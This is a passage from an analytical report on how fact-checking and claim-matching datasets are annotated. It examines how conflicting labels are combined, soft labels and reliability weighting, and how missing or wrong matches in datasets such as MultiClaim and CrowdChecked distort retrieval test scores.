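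Extra options are therefore useful when each corresponds to something a user of the data might do. "Somewhat Similar" is useful because a fact-checker may want to see an article that covers part of a message. Kazemi and colleagues always meant to merge "Somewhat Dissimilar", so it had no separate use for them. The Texas instructions list five degrees, from "Not at all helpful" to "Extremely helpful", but two annotators who would both send a journalist the same article can still disagree over whether it is "very" or "extremely" helpful.

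Annotators need an "unsure" option, because a forced guess looks like any other label. How a project handles the "unsure" answers matters just as much. Kazemi and colleagues counted "Probably", their answer for messages with missing context, as "Yes", whereas Vykopal and colleagues reviewed each "Cannot tell" and changed it to "Yes" or "No". A message that depends on a missing picture could therefore get a positive label in one project and a negative one in the other, although the annotators had the same doubt. Reviewers who also lack the picture have no better basis for a decision than the annotators did. It would be better to publish the "unsure" answers unchanged and let users decide whether to leave those pairs out.

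A single "unsure" button combines three different problems. The annotator may not have the post's picture, may not know the subject, or may find the post ambiguous even with all the facts. Finding the picture would solve the first problem and asking an expert would solve the second, but only the third is a lasting feature of the post. Three short options would record them separately. The "not applicable" answer in Kazemi and colleagues' similarity task had a similar weakness, because it covered both messages in the wrong language and messages without a claim.

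*Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a schema in which online workers labeled each pair of a false claim and a tweet as entailment, contradiction or neutral. This separates tweets that support the claim from tweets that deny it, but there is no category for a tweet that reports the claim without taking sides. An annotator would probably label such a tweet neutral, along with tweets that have nothing to do with the claim. Annotators can keep these cases apart by deciding first whether the claim is present and then what stance the tweet takes, as Srba and colleagues did with articles.

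Splitting a question helps only if annotators settle the first part before they answer the second. Kazemi and colleagues had a separate task for finding claims, but only one message in each pair had to pass it. The other might contain no claim, so annotators disagreed about this again when they compared the two. Requiring both messages to pass would have kept most of these disagreements out of the similarity scores, but annotators would still have disagreed about which messages contained claims.

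QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, wrote its *Annotation Instructions Tutorial* for tweets about Covid-19. The tutorial goes further by having annotators answer seven questions about each tweet, including whether it contains a factual claim, whether the claim is true and whether it could do harm. Annotators must also judge each tweet as of the time it was posted, an instruction that the answer options could not convey on their own. For example, the tutorial treats Donald Trump's statement that the risk to most Americans was very low as true when he made it but false by the time of annotation. For claim matching, a similar rule would settle whether later court decisions or new figures should affect a label.

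*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that under the prescriptive approach, readers can see the guidelines and the labels but not which guideline led to which label. It proposes having annotators record the guidelines they relied on for each item, as an earlier project on antisemitism did. Choosing a guideline from a list is quicker than writing an explanation. If two annotators choose different guidelines for the same item, the team learns which ones overlap, and if neither can find a suitable one, the team learns that the guidelines don't cover that case.

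A rule number does not show how an annotator understood a post, which matters most when the claim is implied. Wührl and Klinger required annotators to write out the claim whenever they labeled it implicit. In claim matching, annotators could write out the post's claim before seeing the checked claim, so that its wording would not influence their reading. If one annotator writes "the vaccine causes infertility" and another writes "nobody knows how the vaccine affects fertility", their answers show where their readings differ.

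The main drawback is time. Wührl and Klinger's annotators needed about 3.3 hours for 100 tweets, or two minutes each, including marking the words that expressed an explicit claim. At that pace, one annotator would need more than 500 hours for a dataset the size of AMC-16K. A large project could ask annotators for written claims only in the pilot and in a small random sample of each later batch, and have them pick a rule from the list for everything else.

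## How conflicting judgements become one label

Even good guidelines leave some disagreements, and most datasets still need one gold label per item. Suppose two of three annotators say that a post matches a checked claim and the third says it does not. The label depends on the team's rule:

| Rule | Label for this pair | What the rule discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Match | The dissenting vote and the narrowness of the result |
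| Unanimity | No match | Both votes for a match |
| One vote is enough | Match | The vote against |
| Joint adjudication | Whatever the annotators agree on after discussion | Their first answers, and who gave way |
| Senior judge | Whatever the judge decides | The annotators' answers, if the judge disagrees |
| Dropping disputed items | None | The pair itself |
| Weighting by reliability | Match, unless the dissenter outweighs the other two | Much of what low-scoring annotators think |
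| Soft label | 67% match | Who disagreed, and why |

### Counting votes

With three annotators and two possible answers, a majority vote always produces a label, but the label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers judge each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments for sexism. Their counts imply that 43% of the comments labelled sexist had one dissenter. A different panel could also easily reverse a narrow vote. If 60% of all suitable annotators would answer yes, the majority of a random panel of three would still answer no 35% of the time.

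When annotators can choose from more than two answers, there may be no majority. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) describes a dataset in which three annotators judged each pairing of a sentence with a checked claim. The team used the majority answer and, where there was none, discussed the pair with additional people. Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.42, so many of the less common labels probably had only two votes.

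Some teams resolve disagreements by ranking some labels above others. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), "Supported" and "Refuted" take precedence over "NotEnoughInfo" because they come with evidence. This makes sense if the annotators who chose "NotEnoughInfo" missed that evidence. If they read the same passage and judged it insufficient, the rule favours whoever required the least evidence. The team's automatic procedure settled 98% of the verdict labels, and two further annotators discussed the rest. Two new annotators then relabelled 50 claims using the original passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them, which is reassuring, although the sample is small.

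A precedence rule can settle so many cases because most disagreements over verdicts involve the "neutral" option. In an early version of *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset that compares claims with Wikipedia passages, annotators split between "neutral" and one of the other two verdicts in 31,144 tasks, compared with 6,248 in which they split between "supported" and "refuted".

Accepting a match on a single vote follows similar reasoning, since an annotator who finds the claim can point to the words that express it. The rule suits tasks in which annotators pick matches from long lists and easily overlook some, but it also accepts every match that a single annotator read too generously.

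### Discussion and senior judges

Discussion can correct mistakes, such as an overlooked word. But annotators also give way to more confident or senior colleagues, and the final label looks the same in either case.

Arora and colleagues resolved all their disagreements jointly. If the pairs on which both annotators had agreed kept their labels, they accepted 242 of the 855 disputed pairs in the main dataset as matches (28%), and 18 of the 48 in the sample of system output (38%). They therefore rejected most of the disputed pairs. The annotators may have corrected matches that they had accepted too quickly, or they may have found it easier to defend doubting a match than accepting it.

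A senior judge can apply one standard consistently, but the labels then depend on how that person reads the posts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes how to build expert-labelled data for checking AI judges, adds two safeguards. The team revises its labelling rules when the same kind of dispute recurs, and refers cases of "reasonable pluralism", in which experts disagree deeply for good reasons, to a larger group. This reduces any one person's influence, but the group must still choose one answer.

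### One study, three results

The choice of rule can change a study's findings. The middle column of this table shows the results Arora and colleagues report. The percentages in the other two columns were calculated for this report from their counts of each annotator's original answers.

| Finding | Both annotators must say "match" | After discussion | One annotator is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs, out of 11,900 | 674 (5.7%) | 916 (7.7%) | 1,529 (12.8%) |
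| Claims that recur on Bluesky, out of 340 | 102 (30.0%) | 140 (41.2%) | 170 (50.0%) |
| Correct matches by the system, out of 186 | 117 (62.9%) | 135 (72.6%) | 165 (88.7%) |

The 102 claims are those for which each annotator found at least one matching post, even if the annotators chose different posts. The number would be the same or lower if they had to agree on a particular post.

After discussion, the annotators kept most of the disputed claims even though they rejected most of the disputed pairs. They had disagreed on whether 68 claims recurred, and the final total was 38 higher than the number both had initially counted as recurring. A claim recurs if a single post matches it, so a claim with several disputed posts was kept if they accepted just one of those posts.

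Arora and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 65.8% to 78.5% for their system's precision, the share of its matches that are correct. Both alternative figures fall outside this interval, which accounts for sampling error in the 186 matches but not for uncertainty in the adjudicated labels. The choice of rule for combining conflicting judgements changes the precision by 26 percentage points, about twice the width of the interval.

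The conclusion that claims often recur holds under every rule, since the rate is three in ten even under the strictest. Whether the system is accurate enough to use is much less certain. A platform would put a note under the wrong post in 11% of cases under the loosest rule and 37% under the strictest.

For these data, discussion is probably better than either way of counting votes, because 13 of the 48 disputes came from reading errors that annotators could correct on a second look. The case for discussion is weaker when annotators differ in interpretation. A fuller report of the system's accuracy would include the shares of matches that both annotators accepted (63%), that both rejected (11%), and that they disagreed on (26%).

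### Two matching votes

Srba and colleagues combined several rules to decide whether a medical article contained a checked claim:

1. Two annotators judge the pair. If their answers differ, up to three more people judge it.
2. The team removes every "Can't tell".
3. If at least two of the remaining answers are the same, that answer becomes the label.
4. If not, "Present" and "Suggestive" count as the same answer. If this produces a match, the label is "Suggestive".
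5. If there is still no match, the team drops the pair as difficult or disputable.

The label for the article's stance on the claim also needed two matching answers. Of the 323 pairs in which the claim was present, 14 have no stance label.

The fourth step is a sensible compromise. When one annotator answers "Present" and the other answers "Suggestive", they agree that the claim is there in some form, and the team records the more cautious answer. But the case then gets the same label as one in which both annotators answered "Suggestive".

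Removing "Can't tell" answers loses more information. If three of five annotators answer "Can't tell" and two answer "Not present", the label becomes "Not present", although most annotators were unsure.

Stopping as soon as two people agree saves work, but it makes the result depend on who answers first. If five people would split three to two between "Present" and "Not present", and they answer in random order, the smaller side reaches two votes first 30% of the time.

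Such cases were uncommon. Pairs needed an extra annotator to decide whether the claim was present 8.57% of the time, and to decide stance 6.94%. In an initial batch of 200 pairs, each judged by three people, only three pairs ended without a label. Srba and colleagues also stopped using some claims, such as "There are more doctors", that had drawn many "Can't tell" answers because they were too general. Software that searches for repeated claims may still encounter claims like these.

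### Why dropping hard cases makes a test easier

Dropping disputed items makes the test cleaner, but software in real use still has to handle ambiguous posts. If it makes more mistakes on those posts, its test score will overstate its performance in real use.

In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study of sexism detection, the three main models disagreed with the majority label on 30% to 45% of the comments that had divided the annotators, but on only 9% to 23% of the others. If 31% of comments are disputed, as in their combined test set, a model that is wrong on 35% of disputed comments and 15% of the rest has an overall error rate of 21%. Dropping the disputed comments lowers that rate to 15% without any change to the model.

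The disputed comments also make the models look weaker than they are. On each of these comments, one of the three annotators disagreed with the majority, so an annotator picked at random would be "wrong" a third of the time. A model with a 35% error rate on these comments does about as well as one of the annotators.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found a similar drop in model performance on offensive language when annotators agreed less, and warned that high scores may come from a lack of difficult examples. Removing ambiguous items from the training data did less harm in that study. Models handled the most ambiguous test items best after training on clear and mildly ambiguous examples.

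*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) accepts that researchers may discard ambiguous benchmark items, depending on what they want to test. It also suggests counting any answer as correct if trustworthy annotators chose it. This works when a question has several possible answers. With a yes-or-no match label, both answers would be correct for every disputed pair, so researchers could not use those pairs to evaluate the software. Separate scores for agreed and disputed pairs are more informative.

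The three pairs missing from Srba and colleagues' first batch can have made little difference to the measured accuracy of their best method for finding claims. That method was right on 67% of all labelled pairs. If it did equally well on the first batch, getting all three missing pairs wrong would lower its accuracy there by only about one percentage point. Missing items may have a much larger effect in datasets that keep only items on which everyone agrees.

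### Weighting annotators by reliability

A team can give more weight to annotators who seem reliable instead of counting every vote equally. The early version of *AmbiFC* used MACE, a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of answers. The team kept the 95% of annotations with the lowest estimated uncertainty, and so discarded some of the hardest cases.

Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, propose a simpler method called EffiARA. Six students compared posts on X with debunked claims about the war in Ukraine and labelled each post as misinformation, a debunk or other. They shared some posts with other annotators and relabelled some of their own after a break of two weeks. Each annotator then received a score:

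reliability = λ × agreement with oneself + (1 − λ) × average agreement with others

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. Cook and colleagues tried each part alone and an equal mix, and scaled the scores so that the average annotator has a reliability of 1. For their experiments they merged "debunk" with "other". With an equal mix, two annotators had the highest and lowest scores:

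| | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 4 | 1.157 | 0.891 | 1.038 |
| Annotator 5 | 0.824 | 1.119 | 0.959 |

Annotator 4 was the most consistent of the six but agreed least with the others, as one would expect from a careful person who understands the question differently. The formula gives that person the most influence. Annotator 5 was the least consistent but agreed most with the others. A project team that wants its labels to reflect the group's shared reading might prefer a lower λ.

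In training, the scores give more weight to the model's mistakes on posts labelled by more reliable annotators. When two people have labelled a post, the scores also weight the average of their answers. Each annotator rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which Cook and colleagues converted to a probability between 50% and 100%. Suppose Annotator 4 is certain that a post is misinformation, and Annotator 5 chooses "other" with a confidence of 3, which leaves a 25% probability of misinformation. The plain average is 62.5%, and the weighted average is 64%.

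Cook and colleagues trained two language models on the labels. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two labels, and the weighted rows use the equal mix:

| Training labels | TwHIN-BERT | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.699 | 0.738 |
| Single labels, weighted | 0.677 | 0.726 |
| Soft labels | 0.691 | 0.730 |
| Soft labels, weighted | 0.740 | 0.756 |

Weighted soft labels did best with both models. The improvement over plain single labels was statistically significant for TwHIN-BERT (p = 0.008) but not for Llama (p = 0.675). The evidence for weighting is weak, because the highest combined score is only 8% above the lowest, and weighting made results worse when the labels were single. The test was also small and easy, since it used only the 556 posts on which two annotators had chosen the same label with a confidence of at least 3, and just 80 of these were misinformation.

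Weighting also assumes there is a correct answer that some annotators find more often than others. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining labels as a problem of social choice, the study of how groups turn individual views into a decision. In that view, a reliability score gives some annotators more say. This is easy to justify when annotators disagree because some misread the post, but harder when they differ over what a reasonable reader would take it to mean.

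### Soft labels

A soft label avoids choosing a winner by recording the share of annotators who gave each answer. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024), in *AMBIFC*, used soft labels in a later version of the Wikipedia dataset. They turned questions that people had typed into a search engine into claims, and online workers judged whether passages supported or refuted them. Each passage received two judgements, and three more if either was not neutral, so every passage with possible evidence had at least five. These are some of the results:

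| Claim | Evidence in the passage | Supported | Neutral | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having six wisdom teeth is rare | Most adults have four, but some have more or fewer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | They resemble British coins and sometimes circulate in Britain | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| You cannot have a skunk as a pet | Britain allows it without a licence | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The soft label for the claim about wisdom teeth is 60% supported and 40% neutral. A majority vote would record "supported" and lose the objection that the passage doesn't state how rare it is to have six. The dispute over the coins depends partly on whether "can" means that people manage to spend them or that the law allows them to.

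Workers could mark a judgement as uncertain or mark a neutral passage as relevant. A single label would match only 66.9% of the individual judgements on passages with either mark, compared with 93.4% on the rest.

Glockner and colleagues conclude that disagreement reflects ambiguity rather than noise, and their evidence is fairly good. When they checked the workers' answers, only 3.2% broke the guidelines. Workers also disagreed more about claims with vague words or missing conditions, such as the country where someone keeps a skunk. In a sample of 384 items, these and other features of the text accounted for 37% of the variation in agreement. The rest could come from errors as well as other kinds of ambiguity.

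Two judgements are too few for a soft label. Glockner and colleagues estimate that when the first two workers both chose "neutral", further workers would have disagreed in 0.9% of cases overall, but in 20.9% of cases where the passage showed signs of uncertainty. For this reason, they excluded neutral passages marked as relevant from their experiments, even though the project was designed to preserve disagreement.

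To test software, they measured how closely its predicted shares matched the workers' shares:

score = 1 − ½ × the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares

If a model assigns a 100% probability to the claim about wisdom teeth being supported, the differences are 40, 40 and 0 percentage points, and the score is 0.6. Models trained on soft labels averaged 0.826, compared with 0.765 for comparable models trained on single labels. Leaving the uncertain passages out of soft-label training lowered the score on those passages from 0.751 to 0.642 but raised it slightly on the others, from 0.905 to 0.928.

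This measure scores software on how well it predicts disagreement, which favours soft labels. Soft labels do not reliably improve the final yes-or-no decision. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, they brought no significant improvement in any group of disputed posts. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels usually moved their fine-tuned models closer to the annotators on disputed comments, but further from them on unanimous ones. None of their models reliably predicted which comments people would disagree about.

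Cook and colleagues also object that soft labels usually treat every disagreement as legitimate. One of their debunked claims says that mosques stayed open during the Covid lockdown while churches had to close. A post says only that churches had to close. The false part of the claim is that mosques stayed open, but an annotator who thinks it is the closure of churches will label the post as misinformation. If annotators split evenly, a soft label would record lasting ambiguity, although one sentence from the fact-check would resolve the disagreement.

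### Carrying disagreement into an estimate

Researchers can also keep single labels and include the annotators' disagreements in the uncertainty of their results. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) does this for posts from six platforms in four countries. In each language, a junior fact-checker labelled about 3,000 posts and a senior one independently labelled 20% of them. The two then discussed the posts they had labelled differently and agreed on a label for each.

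Amarasinghe and colleagues used the double-checked posts to measure how often review changed the junior's labels, then simulated similar changes in the remaining posts. For example, if review changed 5% of the junior's "legitimate" labels to misinformation, each simulation would change about 5% of the remaining "legitimate" labels in the same way, with the exact number varying by chance. They ran the simulation 500 times, allowing for changes in every direction, and calculated the share of misinformation each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the error range.

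A further simulation also varied the posts and the search keywords that had found them. The percentages below are the share of misinformation among posts labelled as misinformation, credible or unverifiable:

| Estimate | French | Polish | Slovak | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 17.5% (15.9–19.3) | 6.0% (5.0–7.2) | 7.6% (6.5–8.8) | 5.0% (4.0–6.2) |
| Corrected for disagreement | 19.7% (18.9–20.6) | 6.7% (6.2–7.2) | 8.2% (7.7–8.7) | 5.0% (4.2–5.8) |
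| Also allowing for keywords and sampling | 19.8% (16.7–23.1) | 6.6% (4.0–9.2) | 8.9% (5.5–16.3) | 5.0% (3.2–7.2) |

Disagreement mainly shifted the estimates, while the choice of keywords widened the ranges most. A range that allows only for sampling error does not account for this shift. For example, the corrected French estimate of 19.7% lies above the entire original range. For French posts on Facebook, the correction raised the estimate from 16.0% to 21.3%.

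The ranges in the middle row understate the uncertainty in the labels. The simulation treats the rates of change in the double-checked posts as exact, even when they come from a small sample. For Polish posts on Facebook, it gives 9.0% with a range from 9.0% to 9.0%. Only about 100 of those posts had a second label, and a different 100 might well have included a relevant change. The method also treats the agreed label as correct, so it ignores the possibility that a different senior fact-checker would have decided differently.

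Amarasinghe and colleagues recommend publishing such estimates only with a measure of uncertainty. The share of recurring claims that Arora and colleagues report could carry a similar warning. The figures of 30% and 50% show how much that share depends on the annotators' disagreements, though they are not a confidence interval.

### One answer or a record of several

The strongest practical argument for a single label is that someone eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a platform should show a correction under a post. Also, if annotators disagreed because of a misreading, keeping the disagreement only preserves the mistake.

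The argument for keeping individual answers is that some posts support more than one reading. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the spread of their answers is a far better guide to how people judge an item than any one vote. Later users of the data also cannot recover the original votes from a single label, so they cannot tell which decisions were close.

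These arguments concern different things, because a platform can make one decision even if the dataset records several opinions. *VeriTrail* found both errors and reasonable differences among its annotators, and suggests publishing the spread of answers alongside the single label. For match labels, that would mean keeping each annotator's first answer, the adjudicated label and a short reason for any change.

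The extra work depends on how many people label each item. Projects that already use two or three annotators only have to save the judgements they collected, but two annotators can produce only shares of 0%, 50% and 100%. Collecting five judgements for each of Arora and colleagues' 11,900 pairs would take another 35,700 judgements. Adding three annotators only for the 855 disputed pairs would take 2,565, but would miss any pair that the first two both misread. With five judgements per pair, a platform could show a note only when four of the five annotators accept the match, while a newsroom tool using the same data could alert a journalist when two do.

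## Missing and wrong matches, and their effect on test scores

Adjudication settles only the pairs that someone has read, and in a large dataset people read very few of the possible pairs. In Pikuliak and colleagues' MultiClaim dataset, any of the 28,092 posts could match any of the 205,751 fact-checks, giving about 5.8 billion pairs. At ten seconds a pair, one annotator would need roughly 16 million hours, or almost 9,000 working years, to check them all.

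Many researchers therefore let software choose which pairs people see. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* started with 700 sentences and 16,636 checked claims, which made 11,645,200 possible pairs. The team used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, to find 15 claims for each sentence. They read these 10,500 pairs and kept 1,694 for detailed labelling. Srba and colleagues also used a search engine to pick candidates, but the article contained the claim in only about 10% of the 197 pairs that received a label in their first batches.

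Tests conventionally count unlabelled pairs as non-matches, so a system gets no credit for returning a correct but unlabelled fact-check. The 16,000 pairs that Vykopal and colleagues labelled are an exception, because an annotator assigned each "No" label.

The assumption that an unlabeled pair does not match is almost always right for random pairs, but it is much less reliable for the pairs a good system returns, since the system selects them for similarity. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) examined a model that looks for questions with the same meaning, and reports a manual check of 100 cases in which the model found a match but the dataset assumed there was none. The assumption was right in 92% of the cases drawn from random pairs, but in only 72% of those drawn from similar pairs.

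Fact-checking datasets are especially likely to miss matches because organisations often check the same claim. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) contains 118,112 claims from 39 organisations that publish in English. Of these, 7,327 overlapped with another organisation's work and covered 2,977 distinct claims, or about 2.5 fact-checks each. A post that repeats one of these claims has two or three valid matches, but whoever flagged the post may have linked it to only one. MultiClaim draws on 142 organisations and has 31,305 links, an average of 1.1 per post.

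### How many matches MultiClaim lacks

Pikuliak and colleagues reread 100 links and found that the text of the post supported 87 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the share of supported links in the whole dataset is 79% to 92%.

To find missing links, they had six retrieval systems each return ten fact-checks for each of the 87 posts. Many results overlapped, leaving 3,390 different pairs of posts and fact-checks. Three of the researchers judged whether each fact-check was valid and useful for the post, and a pair counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. Of the 719 correct pairs, only 96 were already in the dataset. The dataset had 105 links for these posts, so the systems had missed nine.

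The researchers conclude that there are roughly seven times as many matches as the dataset records. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate an animal population when they mark some animals and count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. The systems found 96 of the 105 known links, or 91%. If they also found 91% of all the matches, there would be about 786 in total, or 7.5 times the known number. Known links may be easier to find than unknown ones, in which case the true total is higher.

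The estimate also depends on the annotators' standard. A fact-check can be useful for a post that does not make the checked claim, so some of the 623 new matches would not count under a stricter definition. Pairs of annotators agreed on 82.2%, 85.5% and 92.9% of the results. When three people split over a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so these rates imply that the annotators split on some 670 results (about 20%), nearly as many as the 719 accepted matches. If each annotator accepted about as many results as the majority did, the three Cohen's kappas would be around 0.47, 0.57 and 0.79.

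Even so, the gap would stay large unless a stricter standard removed most of the new matches. Other fields have gaps of similar size. In a test of Chinese medical search, *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) reports an average of 0.81 relevant documents per query under the original labels and 9.11 after a language model relabelled the top 50 results.

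Two thirds of the 719 matches link a post to a fact-check in another language. In 336 of them, the fact-check is in neither the post's language nor English. MultiClaim has almost no matches of this kind. A fact-checker has little reason to link a local post to an article in a third language, although a colleague abroad could use that article.

### What fuller labels do to the scores

Pikuliak and colleagues scored all six systems on the 87 posts under both sets of labels. Besides success@10, they calculated recall@10, the share of all labelled matches that appear among the ten results. GTR-T5 and MPNet both compare texts by meaning, but GTR-T5 uses English translations while MPNet uses the original languages. "Fine-tuned" versions had extra training on MultiClaim.

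| System | Success@10, original labels | Success@10, fuller labels | Recall@10, original labels | Recall@10, fuller labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-T5 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| GTR-T5, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| BM25, English translations | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| MPNet, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| BM25, original languages | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
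| MPNet | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The systems returned the same results in both cases, and only the labels changed. GTR-T5's success rate rose from 0.70 to 0.93, so in about three quarters of its apparent failures, it had found a fact-check that nobody had linked to the post.

Recall fell because adding matches increases the number a system is expected to find. If a post has one labelled match and the system returns it, recall for that post is 100%. If annotators then find seven more matches, three of which the system had returned, recall drops to 50% (four of eight). Success@10 can only rise when matches are added, so incomplete labels understate it. Incomplete labels can make recall too high or too low, and here they made it too high.

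The gaps between systems also changed. GTR-T5 led BM25 on English translations by 3 points under the original labels and by 8 under the fuller ones. In the original languages, BM25's lead over MPNet shrank from 9 points to 1, and MPNet overtook it in recall. BM25 can hardly match texts in different languages because they share few words. The original labels contained few such matches, which hid most of this weakness. Pikuliak and colleagues also conclude that their dataset favours BM25.

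With only 87 posts, the margins of error are between 5 and 10 points, so some of these changes in ranking could be due to chance. But every system's success rate rose, and those increases are too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

These systems are old, and their scores are a poor guide to what retrieval can do now. In the 2025 competition that Peng and colleagues ran on MultiClaim and newer data, the best entry averaged 0.96 when posts and claims were in the same language and reached 0.86 across languages. Peng and colleagues take the lower cross-language scores as a sign that this task is harder. It probably is, partly because systems had to search all 272,447 claims instead of those in one language. But labels are still missing, most often for matches across languages, so some of the gap may be correct answers that were scored as failures.

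### Two accounts of the same 100 links

Peng and colleagues write that the inspection of 100 links "confirmed the absence of false positives" but that roughly 15% of links rely on pictures or videos. Pikuliak and colleagues had described 87 of the links as correct and listed the other 13 under noise. The two accounts agree on what the annotators found but differ on whether to judge a match by the whole post, as its readers saw it, or by the text that the software receives.

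All 100 links were right by a fact-checker's standard, but about one in eight would train a text-only system on an answer that the text does not support. The sample is also too small to show that MultiClaim has no wrong links. Finding none among 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or some 900 wrong links in the full dataset.

Peng and colleagues add that the posts that depend on pictures cannot be matched from text alone. The competition results cast doubt on this, since the best entry found a recorded match for 96% of posts in the same-language track. The test posts were new, so fewer of them may have needed a picture. Systems also received any words that software could read in the pictures, and had ten attempts per post. Pikuliak and colleagues offer a further explanation for the high score: a system can find the right fact-check because it mentions the same people or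 places as the post. A post that says only "Look at this!" under a photo of a named politician might lead to the right article without containing any claim. The match would then count as correct, even though no careful reader could justify it from the text.

### Adding links through shared fact-checks

To recover some of the missing matches, Peng and colleagues applied the rule that if two posts are linked to the same fact-check, any other fact-check linked to one post should also be linked to the other. This added 3,351 pairs.

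The rule works well when both fact-checks examine the same claim, for example because a French and a Spanish organisation each wrote about it. It fails when a post makes several claims. Suppose post A says that ivermectin makes men sterile and that Covid vaccines contain microchips. Post B mentions only ivermectin, and post C only microchips:

| | Fact-check on ivermectin | Fact-check on microchips |
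|---|---|---|
| Post A | Linked by a fact-checker | Linked by a fact-checker |
| Post B | Linked by a fact-checker | Added by the rule, wrongly |
| Post C | Added by the rule, wrongly | Linked by a fact-checker |

All four original links are correct, but the rule produces two false ones. If ten posts resembled B and ten resembled C, the rule would produce 20 false links from post A alone. A test would then count a system as successful if it returned the microchip article for post B, so the false links raise scores, whereas missing links lowered them.

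The rule is correct only if two claims that match a third always match each other. This is true under Full Fact's strict definition, which requires matching claims to have the same truth conditions, but not when a match can cover part of a post. Panchendrarajan and colleagues checked their largest groups of claims for this error, but Peng and colleagues don't estimate how many of their 3,351 additions are wrong. One person could check them all in about 56 hours, at a minute each.

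The rule also fails to add most of the missing matches. MultiClaim has 31,305 links, so at least 174,000 of its fact-checks have no linked post, and the rule cannot link any of them to one. If the ratio that Pikuliak and colleagues found in their sample held across the dataset, about 200,000 matches would be missing, and 3,351 additions would supply fewer than 2% of them.

### Unlabelled matches in training

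Missing labels can also cause a system to learn the wrong thing. Training needs examples of non-matches as well as matches. Pikuliak and colleagues paired posts with random fact-checks, which are almost certain to be real non-matches but are too easy to distinguish from matches. After a few rounds of training, their models separated the two almost perfectly and had little left to learn.

Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, tried harder examples from an updated version of MultiClaim. For each post, they took the ten most similar fact-checks not linked to it. One of their examples pairs a post with a fact-check about a similar abortion proposal in a different US state, and a system should learn to tell such claims apart. But unlabelled matches are also most common among the most similar fact-checks.

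In the inspection by Pikuliak and colleagues, annotators accepted 623 (19%) of the 3,294 results that had no link in the dataset as matches. At that rate, about two of the ten supposed non-matches for each post would be matches. The share may be lower in the later study, because Ramponi and colleagues removed all fact-checks without a linked post and so had fewer candidates.

Their systems still did better when trained on similar non-matches than on random ones, so the harder examples seem to have helped more than the mislabelled ones hurt. But the test labels have the same gaps as the training labels, so a system that has learned to reject unlabelled matches is not penalized for it and may even score higher. Measuring the harm would require a test set with more complete labels.

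Relabelling doubtful examples to correct a dataset also introduces new errors. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used language models to find relevant passages that a search dataset treated as irrelevant. For a query about which of two named publications was a food magazine, the model accepted passages about other food magazines as relevant.

### Wrong matches from replies

CrowdChecked, by contrast, contains far too many matches. Hardalov and colleagues drew its 332,660 pairs from Twitter threads, pairing each Snopes article with both the tweet directly above the link to it and the opening tweet of the thread.

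To estimate how many pairs were correct, they divided the collection into ten groups by word overlap and drew about 15 threads from each, since a plain random sample would have consisted mostly of pairs with hardly a word in common. Word overlap is the number of words shared by the tweet and the article's headline or subheading, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Three annotators judged the 150 cases, with an agreement of 0.75 (Fleiss' kappa). Most pairs in the sample were correct, so agreement might differ in the full collection, where most are wrong.

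This table combines the six groups with the highest overlap. The last column multiplies each group's share of the collection by the share of correct pairs for the tweet directly above the link:

| Word overlap | Share of all pairs | Correct, tweet above the link | Correct, opening tweet | Correct pairs as a share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 62.57% | 5.88% | 0% | 3.68% |
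| 0.1 to 0.2 | 18.98% | 36.36% | 14.29% | 6.90% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.21% | 46.67% | 50.00% | 4.77% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.17% | 76.47% | 78.57% | 3.19% |
| 0.4 and above | 4.02% | about 92% | about 92% | 3.69% |

The last column adds up to 22.2%. The same calculation for opening tweets gives 14.8%. A simple average over the ten groups would give about 72%, because it gives the tiny groups at the top the same weight as the huge one at the bottom.

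Hardalov and colleagues warn that these estimates are imprecise. The 5.88% figure is one correct pair in a sample of 17, which represents more than 200,000 pairs. One more correct pair in that sample would have raised the overall estimate from 22% to 26%. Allowing for the small samples in every group, the overall estimate has a rough 95% range of 17% to 37%.

They also give an estimate of 27.1%, based on grouping the same pairs by their similarity according to a language model. This figure is probably too high, because the annotators' sample was deliberately chosen to include many pairs with high word overlap. Within each of the new groups, the judged pairs therefore share more words than is typical and are more likely to be correct.

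One of the training sets keeps only pairs with an overlap above 0.3. By these estimates, this filter raises the share of correct pairs from 22% to about 84%, but it also discards roughly two thirds of all the correct pairs in the collection.

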